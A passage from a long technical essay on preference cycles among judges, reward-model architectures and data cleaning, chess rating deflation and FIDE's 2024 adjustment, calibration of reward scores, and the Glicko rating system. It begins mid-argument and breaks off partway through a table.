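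A group of judges can produce a cycle in the same way, even if each judge's ranking never changes. Suppose 40% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, while 30% rank them B, C, A and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, as in the mixed table above. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a symmetric example in which each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time. The log-odds around that cycle sum to 3 log 2, or 2.08, so no reward function can fit all three preferences.

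Pooling consistent judges can explain only some cycles. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three win rates in a pool of consistent judges cannot sum to more than 200%. The limit also holds if each judge follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, because such a judge chooses like someone who draws a new ranking at random each time. The win rates in the mixed table sum to exactly 200%, but the Go programs' win rates sum to 230%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. An auditor who finds a sum clearly above 200% can therefore rule out disagreement between consistent judges as the sole cause. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether disagreement explains the cycle by recording who gave each label and repeating the test for each judge.

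Dong and colleagues add that a reward model's internal representation of text affects which cycles are visible. If the network can't distinguish two responses, it averages their comparisons, and a cycle may disappear in the average. They split the model's excess loss into two parts, one from information that the representation discards and one from the remaining preferences that no single score can fit. In tests on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a finer representation reduced the first part and increased the second.

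They also report that total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A finer representation allows every reward function that a coarser one does, so its best possible fit can't be worse. The pattern probably reflects how they fitted or restricted the rewards. Either way, a small cyclic component in a coarse representation of the data does not prove that the judges' preferences are additive.

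### How often judges produce cycles

Ordinary human preference data can rarely show a cycle, because most data sets have one comparison per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. Where judges rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, each ranking is transitive by construction. The clearest signs in large-scale human data that one score may not be enough are therefore indirect, such as the departures from additivity in Chatbot Arena votes between versions of the same model.

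Language-model judges are easier to test, because developers can have them compare every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small judge, Llama-3 8B, on two public preference data sets. The rates are not strictly comparable, because *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some triples in which two verdicts already rule out a cycle, which raises its rates.

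Part of the problem is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular place. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which measured the choices of 20 language models, finds that models with strong position bias are more prone to cycles. More capable models have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Among the 14 models without strong position bias, the correlation is −0.60, but the rank correlation falls to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. More capable judges may therefore produce fewer cycles, though some of the improvement could come from weaker position bias.

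Switching between preference orderings can also produce cycles within one language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's repeated choices can come from several orderings, each transitive, and fits a statistical model that recovers them from the pooled choices. This applies Regenwetter's explanation of human choices to language models. It implies that an average score may look stable even when individual answers follow quite different preferences.

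### How many labels it takes to find a real cycle

Random error alone produces many cycles. If three responses are equally good and a judge compares each pair once, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so a quarter of these triples will look intransitive. The table shows how little one verdict per pair reveals in other cases. Its last column gives the number of labels per pair needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the log-odds around the loop do not sum to zero, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

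| True preferences | Cycles among single verdicts | Labels per pair to detect non-additivity |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs tied | 25% | none to detect |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 84% (additive) | 15% | none to detect |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, A over C 60% (transitive, not additive) | 25% | about 65 |
| A over B 70%, B over C 70%, C over A 60% (a cycle) | 33% | about 25 |

Gemini's rate of 15.3% is thus no higher than we would expect from a noisy judge whose preferences are perfectly additive. A true cycle more than doubles that rate, but many other combinations of preferences produce rates in between, so counting cycles among single verdicts can't identify the cause.

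Proving that a cycle exists takes more labels than detecting non-additivity, because it requires confirming all three majorities. This takes about 150 labels per pair if the weakest preference is 60%, and more than 600 if it is 55%. The 80 games that Bertrand and colleagues required leave an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way for an evenly matched pair, or somewhat less if many games are draws. Testing many triples also produces false alarms, about 50 among 1,000 additive triples if the false-alarm rate is 5%.

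*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a simple count of transitivity violations treats near ties the same as clear reversals. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C with certainty, the count records a violation whether the judge's preference for A over C is 0 or 0.49, although 0.49 is almost a tie. The paper therefore also measures how large the violation is. Dong and colleagues instead count a cycle only if all three preferences exceed 50% by a chosen margin. For a reward model, either method is more useful than a raw count, because a cycle of 51% preferences matters little however the model ranks the three responses.

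Repeated labels must also add information. A language model asked the same question at its most deterministic setting will mostly return the same verdict, so 150 repetitions would add almost nothing to the first. Developers can swap the order of the responses, reword the instructions or use several judges, but they then measure preferences across all those variations combined. With human judges, repeated labels from one person measure something different from labels from many people, for the reasons given above.

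Few developers will pay for hundreds of labels on every pair. They can test more cheaply whether single scores are adequate on average by fitting both single scores and a richer model to part of the comparisons, then seeing which better predicts the rest. The richer model will nearly always fit the training data better, so only the held-out comparisons count as evidence.

### Models that give a response more than a score

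Adding more qualities to a reward model is not enough by itself. If a developer scores responses for helpfulness, accuracy and style and then adds up the results with fixed weights, the total is again a single score. To represent a cycle, the prediction must depend on how the features of the two responses interact. The multidimensional Elo system of Balduzzi and colleagues does this by giving player i a rating rᵢ and, in its simplest version, two further numbers aᵢ and bᵢ. The prediction is

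P(i beats j) = σ( rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ ).

Each pair (a, b) can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a plane. The extra term favours i when j's arrow is less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from i's. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, reproduce rock-paper-scissors. Ratings of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, with arrows of length 0.90, reproduce the mixed table exactly.

On eight Go programs, including those in the cycle, this system reduced the overall prediction error from 0.85 to 0.35 and picked the right favourite in all three pairings in the cycle. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because eight programs form only 28 pairs and the system has 24 parameters to fit them.

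Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and keep only two numbers per player, u and v, with the prediction σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ). They call this a disc game. If every v is positive, it becomes

P(i beats j) = σ( vᵢvⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ) ),

where s = u/v is a player's strength and v is its consistency. Strength decides who is the favourite, and consistency decides how reliably the favourite wins. In the example that Elo ranks wrongly, strengths of 1.51, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.13, 2.94 and 1, reproduce all three win rates in the right order. A is slightly stronger than B but much more erratic.

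Larger tables need a sum of several disc games, and at most one of them can be transitive. Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in a collection of game tables. On average, their method predicted the missing entries better than multidimensional Elo, with fewer parameters. In games generated purely at random, extra parameters made predictions worse. Vadori and Savani found that both methods can rank the players of a transitive game in the wrong order. They construct a transitive game that splits into two cyclic discs, so a cyclic disc does not prove that the players form a cycle.

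The General Preference Model brings the same idea to reward learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the reward model's single output with a vector v for each response. The log-odds that response i beats response j are

s(i, j) = ⟨R vᵢ, vⱼ⟩,

where R turns each successive pair of coordinates by 90 degrees and the brackets denote the inner product. With two coordinates this equals aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ. If the second coordinate is the same constant for every response, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A further part of the network sets the weight of each pair of coordinates according to the prompt.

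The main attraction of the General Preference Model is that it takes less computation than a pairwise preference model, which reads two responses together. To compare ten responses, a pairwise model needs 45 passes through the network, or 90 if it reads each pair in both orders. The General Preference Model needs ten, the same as an ordinary reward model, and swapping the responses always reverses its preference exactly.

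Zhang and colleagues built four sets of artificial cycles from a public data set that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. The test pairs came from the same data set as the training pairs, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can represent cycles than that it can predict new ones. A single score can get at most two of a cycle's three pairs right, or 67%, so most of the Bradley-Terry results are further from guessing than they seem.

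On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the vector model raised the average score by 7.44 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but by only 1.34 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each RewardBench item is a pair of responses with a fixed correct choice, so these gains may be unrelated to cycles. Policies trained for three rounds with the vector model beat a GPT-4 reference more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards, but they also wrote longer responses. After adjustment for length, their win rates were lower than those of the Bradley-Terry policies in all four comparisons.

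Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a structural weakness in the vector model. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The three arrows must surround the centre of the plane, so no fourth arrow can have all of them on its winning side. More coordinates solve this case, but for any fixed number there is some cycle that leaves no room for a dominant response. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore restores the single score beside the vector:

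s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + vᵢᵀW vⱼ,

where W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j swap places. This has the same form as multidimensional Elo, with a neural network producing the numbers. It costs little more than the General Preference Model, since both need one pass per response. On artificial data with a dominant response and a cycle, it learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the vector model with four coordinates, while the version with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

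Its advantage on real data is small. On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model must pick the best of four responses, Huang and colleagues report these averages:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model (best) | Hybrid model (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid model's gains over the better baseline are 1.23 and 0.85 points. Removing secondary features of its design changed its average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, so differences of this size can depend on minor design choices. Huang and colleagues emphasise the category that tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike. The percentages in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead over Bradley-Terry with the Llama model is a single item.

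The formula also doesn't cleanly separate the two parts, because the vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The vector term then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each response against the average opponent, which amounts to another single score. The size of the vector term therefore doesn't directly measure how cyclic a judge's preferences are.

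### Cleaning the data instead

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept single scores and repaired the labels when they developed *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models. They accept that human preferences are often intransitive, and argue that cycles typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators. They use Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to a noisy set of preferences.

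The curation procedure starts with 40 million public preference pairs and keeps 26 million. Language models label each pair in an initial sample by how objective and how controversial it is. In that sample, about three-quarters of the pairs are objective and a similar share have low controversy. The procedure then looks for new examples similar to those the current reward model gets wrong, and language models relabel them using human-verified labels as a guide. At full scale, one filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with either a second reward model or the language-model judges. An experimental version also reverses the labels of discarded pairs and trains on them.

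The results are good evidence for this approach. An earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8% on RewardBench 2, and the new one, trained on the same base with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, scored 84.1%. The hybrid model's cyclic component added less than one point with that base. More data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because adding 12 million uncleaned pairs in an earlier experiment didn't improve on the initial model. Liu and colleagues also compared 27-billion-parameter reward models with the same base, and those with modified losses did worse on average than the plain Bradley-Terry model.

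Human checks suggest that the procedure mostly removes mistakes. Its labels matched human verification for 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for annotators without the full procedure. *ELSPR* (2025) applies a similar remedy to language models used as judges. It represents their verdicts as a tournament and removes intransitive preferences from the training data. Earlier attempts to fix the problem by changing the prompts had achieved little.

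However, this kind of cleaning hides real cycles. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a cycle, so a filter built on such models will always contradict at least one of the cycle's three preferences. In the mixed table, it would probably discard or reverse the labels that favour C over A, although 60% of judges gave them. The cleaned data would then look additive whatever the judges preferred. Common benchmarks would not reveal the loss, because they mostly test whether a model can identify the one correct response. Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences and that their protocol may underrepresent minority preferences.

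The evidence favours cleaner labels and a single score for factual questions and code, where disagreement usually means someone made a mistake. The case for a richer model is strongest for the quarter of prompts that are subjective. Developers can test one there at modest cost if they collect repeated labels before any filter removes the disagreements.

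## Fixing the scale so that scores keep their meaning

Even when one score per response is enough, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a rating of 1500 or a reward of 2 may mean something different next year or on another prompt. Competitive ratings can inflate or deflate, which means they rise or fall without a matching change in strength. By March 2024, FIDE's ratings had deflated so much that it raised about 350,000 of them at once.

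### How FIDE's ratings deflated

The trouble starts when newcomers' first ratings are too low. Suppose a player as strong as an established 1500 joins the list at 1300. When the two meet, the formula gives the established player an expected score of 76%, but the true average is 50%, so at K = 20 the established player loses 5.2 points a game on average. The newcomer, with a K of 40, gains 10.4. By the time the newcomer has climbed 200 points, opponents have lost about 100 in total, though none of them plays any worse. They are now slightly underrated and take points from their next opponents. Games between players with the same K leave the total unchanged, so further play spreads the shortage through the pool without removing it.

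In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the consultant Jeff Sonas (2024) traced most of FIDE's deflation to its formula for first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, 46% of first ratings fell between 1600 and 1899, and the errors in them roughly cancelled. Players who started in the 1100s gained 22 points on average over their next 15 games, while those who started above 2000 lost points. Ratings then became easier to get, especially from 2015, and the most common first ratings dropped to between 1000 and 1199, the range where newcomers gained the most. A first rating based on five games against equal opponents has a standard error of about 155 points, so many of the lowest ones belong to players who happened to play below their usual strength.

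Every January from 2010 onwards, FIDE counted between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, even though the number below 1800 grew enormously. Some of those juniors must have become masters, so Sonas concludes that deflation also held down the number of highly rated players. Deflation reached the best players last because they mostly play one another.

Because the shortage began at the bottom of the rating range, it stretched the scale more than it shifted it. Over the five years to 2023, players with a 200-point advantage scored 68%, compared with an expected 76%. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against players near 1400, when the expected score was 8%. At a 500-point gap, the lower-rated player scored about 15%. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives 4% for that gap and matches a 15% score to a gap of only 296 points.

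Sonas estimates that, for players rated between 1000 and 2000, the real differences in performance were about 60% of the differences in rating. Players near 1600 did worse than expected against weaker opponents and better than expected against stronger ones, so it makes little sense to call any one group overrated. Sonas came to prefer the term "downward expansion" to "deflation".

Favourites may also fall short because juniors improve faster than their ratings and older players decline faster than theirs, an objection that the grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja raised during the public consultation. Sonas's supplemental report from the previous autumn, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2023), therefore separates out players aged 20 to 38. Between 2015 and 2021, these players scored exactly the 55.2% that their ratings predicted. Sonas maintains that ratings are too spread out at every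 age.

Random error also exaggerates rating differences, because the higher-rated player has, on average, had better luck. For a settled rating at K = 20, this error is only about 40 points, far too small to make a 600-point difference in strength appear as a 1,000-point difference in rating. But first ratings are much noisier, so a growing share of newcomers could explain part of the trend.

### The 2024 repair and what followed

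FIDE adopted Sonas's proposals with few changes. Every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received

0.4 × (2000 − rating)

extra points, which took a 1000-rated player to 1400, a 1500 to 1700 and a 1950 to 1970. The formula keeps everyone in order and multiplies every gap below 2000 by 0.6. FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400 and capped first ratings at 2200. (It restored a limit on the rating differences it counts, too, which FIDE (2025) has since lifted for players rated 2650 and above.)

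To stop the deflation from returning, FIDE added the two notional draws against 1800-rated opponents to every newcomer's results. Sonas justifies the draws as a prior guess about a newcomer's strength, to be combined with a handful of real games. About a dozen years earlier, Sonas had suggested the same method with 1600-rated opponents, but officials decided against it, partly because the number seemed arbitrary. Sonas now thinks the ratings would be much better if they had accepted it. The 1800 figure came from simulations. It is less generous than it looks, because it equals 1667 on the old scale.

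The one-off adjustment added about 70 million points to the system, compared with a total deflation that Sonas estimated at about 110 million. It did not directly change the ratings of players above 2000, which were also stretched. A simulation on the games of 2022 and 2023 suggested that the adjustment would close about two-thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores.

*FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, by TarjeiJS, quotes at length a reply to the proposals from Otto Milvang, an arbiter and member of FIDE's Technical Commission. Milvang accepted that the change would reset the existing deflation but saw nothing in it that would prevent more, because talented juniors would still take rating points from established players. He also said that a uniform compression would not help determine whether the gap between average ratings in Germany and India was real.

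Milvang also wanted to abolish the floor. Norway rated players down to 600 until 2017, and after it switched to FIDE ratings, about a third of its players had no rating. Milvang found ratings in the first 300 points above FIDE's floor highly uncertain. This is partly because players who drop below the floor become unrated, and results against unrated players do not count. The new floor also led to an administrative error, in which FIDE did not correctly return such players to the list once they had qualified again. FIDE later reprocessed the affected results, with minor changes to other players' ratings (*Recent changes in rating calculations*, 2025).

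Early results support part of Milvang's forecast. In *FIDE rating changes* (2024), Vlad Ghita, writing as vladchess, found that over the first seven months the average rating rose by 2 points among players under 20, but fell by 3 among those aged 20 to 38 and by 7 among older players. Ghita called the remaining deflation quite mild compared with previous years.

The average first rating in 2023 was 1331, which the formula would convert to 1599. The 28,529 players who joined after the reform averaged only 1571, even though the notional draws should have raised their ratings. We can't tell from averages alone whether newcomers are still underrated, because the people taking up rated chess may have been weaker than before. Sonas's earlier measure, the points that newcomers gain in their first 15 games, is a better test. Ghita reports a similar measure in *Why chess ratings don't mean what they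 used to*, using data to the end of 2025. Players under 18 now gain rating more slowly, which suggests that they start nearer their true strength, but players over 50 still lose the most.

A falling average over the whole list is even weaker evidence, because new players can lower it without anyone's rating changing. Vladchess found that the average fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, while about 3,500 players a month joined a list of roughly half a million. If those newcomers entered about 143 points below the average, they would account for the whole decline.

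### Watching a fixed kind of player

US Chess, the American federation, keeps its own ratings and avoids that problem by tracking one kind of player. The statistician Mark Glickman (2026) explains in *Ratings Committee Report* that the federation's committee monitors established players aged 35 to 45 who were active over the current and previous four years. It aims to keep their ratings at roughly the level of late 1997. Even a large influx of weak beginners affects this measure only through the points they take.

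When the group's ratings fall, US Chess can create more points through its bonus rule. A player who gains more than B × √m points in an event of m games receives the excess a second time. In a four-game event, the bonus starts after a gain of 28 points under the old constant, B = 14, and after 20 under the new one, B = 10. A player who gains 40 points therefore gets 12 extra points under the old constant and 20 under the new. The extra points go mostly to underrated players and aren't deducted from their opponents' ratings.

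Starting in 2023, US Chess cut B from 14 to 12 and then to 10. Glickman reports that ratings in the monitored group have rebounded modestly but remain below the 1997 target. Ratings also show signs of clustering at floor-like values, and the gap between the top and bottom of the pool may be widening. An average for one age group wouldn't reveal either pattern. Because US Chess made changes as recently as January 2025, the committee recommended no further adjustment.

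Scotland's federation creates points differently. Since 1976 it has added points to a junior's rating, based on age, before calculating the opponent's expected score. Two equally rated juniors who draw therefore both gain points. Under FIDE's rules neither rating would change, even though both players have probably improved since their last event. Sonas expects this to be the main weakness of the 2024 reform.

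US Chess's method assumes that active players aged 35 to 45 are about as strong today as active players of that age were in 1997, which nobody can check directly. Sonas's figures are some reason for caution. Elo's 1978 book put the peak age at about 36, but in FIDE games from 2015 to 2021 players outperformed their ratings only until about 29, and those aged 35 to 37 scored 1.8 percentage points below expectation. Ordinary ageing doesn't distort the comparison with 1997, but a change in how fast players age, or in who keeps playing, would.

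Changing a scale also disrupts whatever depends on it. US Chess converts FIDE ratings into its own, so it had to write new formulas when FIDE compressed its scale. After finding a mistake in them, US Chess (2024) applied the corrected version retroactively to the day of the reform. For most players, the new conversion is −1073 + 1.5667 × FIDE rating up to 2000, and 20 + 1.02 × FIDE rating above it. The slope is much steeper below 2000 because FIDE compressed that part of the scale.

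### Which scale problems carry over to reward models

A reward model that developers refit to all their comparisons has no stock of points to pass on. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) makes the point for chess that ratings fitted to results alone depend neither on earlier ratings nor on the order of the games. If a newcomer turns out to be strong, a refit also lowers the penalty for early opponents who lost to them. A refit would still misjudge an improving junior, whose old games reflect a weaker player, but a response is a fixed text and doesn't improve. Even if developers continue training an old reward model on new comparisons, the network has no fixed total of points, because each step changes the scores of many other responses. FIDE's mechanism therefore doesn't operate in reward models, though they have scale problems with other causes.

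When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero level. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt scores of 1 and 0, and two responses to another prompt scores of 6 and 5. A second model that gave 6 and 5 on the first prompt and 1 and 0 on the second would fit the same comparisons equally well. A developer who keeps only training examples with scores above 3 would keep both responses to the second prompt if they used the first model, but both responses to the first prompt if they used the second.

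The same problem arises when reward models are trained separately. If last year's model gave a response 1.7 and this year's gives a newer response 2.9, the difference of 1.2 means nothing, because the two models can differ in both zero level and spread. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) avoid such comparisons in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, used these judges to train story-writing policies, and calculated Elo ratings for the policies from each judge's verdicts and from those of a fixed reference judge. They can compare one policy's 542 points with another's 501 because both ratings come from the same fit to the reference judge's verdicts. They treat ratings under different judges as separate scales, and they leave later training runs off their charts because those runs have no ratings on the common scale.

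The spread of scores can also be too wide, as it was in chess, so that the higher-scoring response wins less often than the scores predict. The usual cause is overfitting from training repeatedly on the same verdicts. Label noise in a few comparisons has a similar effect, because some responses get high scores by luck and then do worse with other judges.

### Anchors, centring and a fixed panel

An anchor is a player, group or response whose score stays constant so that the other scores keep their meaning. Nobody can hold one score constant inside a neural network while the rest of it trains, but a developer can get the same effect afterwards by subtraction. For every prompt x in an evaluation set, the developer stores a response a(x), perhaps one from the starting model, and reports

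r(x, y) − r(x, a(x)).

Subtracting the score of a stored anchor response from the scores of other responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt's arbitrary constant, since every score includes it. Any error in the anchor's score carries over to all the other responses, so subtracting the average score of several anchors is more reliable. If the anchors' errors are independent, averaging four of them cuts the typical error in half. The anchors should stay out of the training data, because repeated training on them could push their scores up or down.

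Reward centring is the looser practice of moving the average score to zero. InstructGPT's developers shifted their reward model so that human-written answers had a mean score of zero. This gives the scale an origin, but it moves every score by the same amount, so the differences between prompts remain as arbitrary as before. Other developers add a small penalty during training on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the two scores for each prompt towards opposite sides of zero without favouring either response. The zero level then depends on the responses in the data, so two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another will both be centred on zero.

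Centring rewards on the current policy's own responses makes the average reward useless for measuring progress, because it is zero after every round no matter what the policy has learned. Centring this way is still useful within a training step, when the algorithm only needs to know which of several responses are better than the policy's average. US Chess would have the same problem measuring progress if it set the average rating of each year's players to 1500.

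Anchors fix the zero level but not the spread. Suppose the two reward models from the example above give these scores to an anchor and to the latest policy's response:

| | Anchor | Policy's response | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model and policy | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| This year's model and policy | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The policy's raw score rose by 1.2, but its lead over the anchor fell from 1.2 to 0.8. Taken as log-odds, these leads predict that judges would choose the policy's response over the anchor's 77% of the time last year and 69% this year. The policy seems to have got worse, though last year's model may have exaggerated the gap. If it exaggerated as much as FIDE's ratings did, last year's lead was really worth about 0.72, or a win rate of 67%, and the policy has improved slightly, provided this year's model is accurate.

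Fresh judgments from a fixed panel provide a check on this conclusion. The panel consists of a set of prompts, stored reference responses and an unchanged procedure for comparing each new policy's responses with the stored ones. It doesn't use the reward model, so changes to the zero level or spread of the model's scores can't affect the results. It also helps to detect scores that rise because the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. However, the panel has sampling error. With 1,000 comparisons a year, the difference between two years' win rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the panel couldn't distinguish 67% from 69%.

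Raychev and colleagues used a panel of this kind. They took prompts from 1,000 pairs of Reddit stories and used the story with more votes in each pair as the reference. Their reference judge was a language model that agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They point out that people wrote these stories, so the agreement doesn't establish that the judge is reliable on what a trained policy writes. Human judges avoid this problem, but they cost more and their standards can change. The developer can detect such a change by mixing some old pairs in with the new ones and having the judges compare them again.

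Even a good panel of references becomes less useful as policies improve. An improvement of 0.2 in log-odds raises a win rate of 50% to 55%, but it raises a win rate of 98% only to 98.4%, which is nearly impossible to measure. Developers therefore need to add stronger references before policies beat the old ones almost every time, and compare the two sets directly to keep scores on the same scale. Using several references is also safer than using one, because where preferences are not additive, a policy can do well against one reference for reasons that don't extend to the others.

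### A calibration plot by score gap

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed win rates, and Sonas's central chart is a good example of how to measure it. The chart plots the favourite's average score against the rating advantage, with one curve for FIDE's table and another for real games. To make the same plot for a reward model, a developer groups comparisons not used in training by the difference between the two scores, then counts how often judges chose the higher-scoring response.

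Suppose there are 1,600 such comparisons, 400 in each group, with these results:

| Average score gap | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Prediction after dividing scores by 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 70% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 89% | 89% |

The observed rates have standard errors between 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points, so the shortfall in the first row could be chance, but the shortfalls in the other rows are too large for that. The observed log-odds are about 0.6 times the score gaps, much as in chess. Dividing every score by 1.67 corrects the spread without changing their order. This divisor, usually called a temperature, should be fitted on one half of the held-out comparisons and tested on the other. If the observed rates depart from the prediction only at large gaps, the scores need a different correction, just as FIDE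 compressed only the ratings below 2000.

The spread matters to training because the RLHF objective turns score gaps into probabilities. If the starting model is equally likely to write two responses and β = 1, the best policy is e^gap times as likely to write the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2.5 makes it 12 times as likely, while the corrected gap of 1.5 makes it 4.5 times as likely. Multiplying every score by the same factor is equivalent to dividing β by that factor, so a developer who chose β by trial and error may have compensated for the excess spread without knowing it. If a refit changes the spread, the same β will have a different effect, and the developer has to adjust it, as US Chess had to adjust its conversion formula.

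A single β cannot correct a spread that is too wide on some prompts and right on others. In chess, a 500-point rating advantage yields a score of about 85% in standard games, 83% in rapid games and 82% in blitz. The differences between arithmetic and poetry prompts may well be larger, and a single plot can hide them when gaps that are too large in one domain offset gaps that are too small in the other. Separate plots for each kind of prompt can show these differences if each group has enough comparisons.

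A well-calibrated score only predicts judges' verdicts. Calibration sets the unit of the scale as the log-odds of a judge's choice, which need not be proportional to how much the difference between two responses matters. If judges agree about trivial formatting errors but disagree about serious questions of tone, the formatting errors will produce larger score gaps.

### When the order of the scores is enough

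Sun and colleagues argue that reward models don't need most of this, because any transformation of the true reward that preserves the ranking of responses will identify good ones equally well. They call this property order consistency and show that the Bradley-Terry model has it.

Developers can also use a simpler method, which is to label each response by whether it won its comparison and train a binary classifier to predict that label from the prompt and the response. Better responses win more often against the same range of opponents, so the classifier's scores put them in the right order. But the gaps between scores reflect average success against the opponents in the data, and aren't the log-odds that one particular response beats another. Sun and colleagues tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs and present the classifier as a more flexible alternative.

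Only the order of the scores matters when a developer draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the best. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3, and the reward model gives their squares, 0, 4 and 9. It still picks the same response. The model could even transform the rewards differently for every prompt, as long as it preserved their order, because the developer compares only responses to the same prompt. But if the developer adds a rule such as "answer only if the best score exceeds 3", the scores also need a fixed scale.

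Ranking responses correctly is no longer enough when training maximises the average score. Suppose one policy's responses are always worth 2, while another's are worth 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first policy is better, with an average true reward of 2 compared with 1.5. Squaring the scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so training would favour the worse policy. This wouldn't matter if a policy could learn the best response to each prompt separately and without a penalty, because both sets of scores would lead to the same responses. But real training steps change many responses at once, and improving some often makes others worse.

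The KL penalty makes the sizes of the gaps matter even on a single prompt. If the starting model writes the three responses equally often and β = 1, the best policy for the true rewards writes the top response 71% of the time, and the best policy for the squared scores writes it 99% of the time. When both policies are scored by the true rewards minus the KL penalty, the first gets 2.25 and the second gets 1.94. Raising β doesn't fully fix this, because the gap between the worst and middle responses is twice the gap between the middle and best ones in the true rewards, but smaller than that gap in the squared scores.

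Sun and colleagues judged their reward models by the quality of the response each one picked out of 500, which depends only on the order of the scores. Their results are therefore good evidence that a classifier can choose among candidates, but they don't show whether its scores would work as well in RLHF with a KL penalty. A developer who wants to use the scores there can first plot the observed win rate against the classifier's score gap, then replace each gap with the log-odds of the win rate at that gap. If the same gap corresponds to different win rates at the top and bottom of the scale, no single curve will fit, and the developer needs to transform the individual scores as well.

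## Tracking uncertainty and change over time

Two scores on the same well-calibrated scale can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one chess player is rated 1600 and another 1500. The first player is 92% likely to be stronger if each rating has a standard error of 50 points, but only 68% likely if each has a standard error of 150. A list of ratings without standard errors doesn't show this difference, and neither does a reward model that returns one number per response.

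Elo's formula treats every rating as equally precise. Glickman (2000) calls this its fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. As a result, the ratings of well-measured players on chess servers kept swinging after a couple of hours of play. In the mid-1990s, Glickman designed the Glicko system, which attaches a rating deviation (RD) to every rating. The RD is a standard error, so a player with a rating of 1850 and an RD of 50 has a true rating between 1750 and 1950 with about 95% probability.

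### How Glicko updates a rating

Glicko processes all of a player's games in one period, such as a month, together. Against opponent j, with rating rⱼ and deviation RDⱼ, a player with rating r has the expected result

Eⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RDⱼ) × (r − rⱼ)/400)), with g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²) and q = ln 10/400 ≈ 0.00576.

This is Elo's formula with an extra factor g, which is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is precise and shrinks as that rating becomes less certain. An uncertain opponent therefore moves the prediction towards 50%. If sⱼ is the actual result, the new deviation RD′ and new rating r′ follow from

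1/RD′² = 1/RD² + q² Σ g(RDⱼ)² Eⱼ(1 − Eⱼ)
r′ = r + q × RD′² × Σ g(RDⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ).

The quantity 1/RD² measures the information behind a rating. Every game adds to it, so playing lowers the RD. Games between evenly matched players add the most because E(1 − E) is largest when E is one half. In the second formula, q × RD′² replaces Elo's K.

In Glickman's published example, a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 plays three games. *Glicko Rating System* (Needham, 2013) reproduces the example in code. The last column here divides the total change among the three games.

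| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | g | Expected result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +47.4 |
| 1550 | 100 | loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −54.3 |
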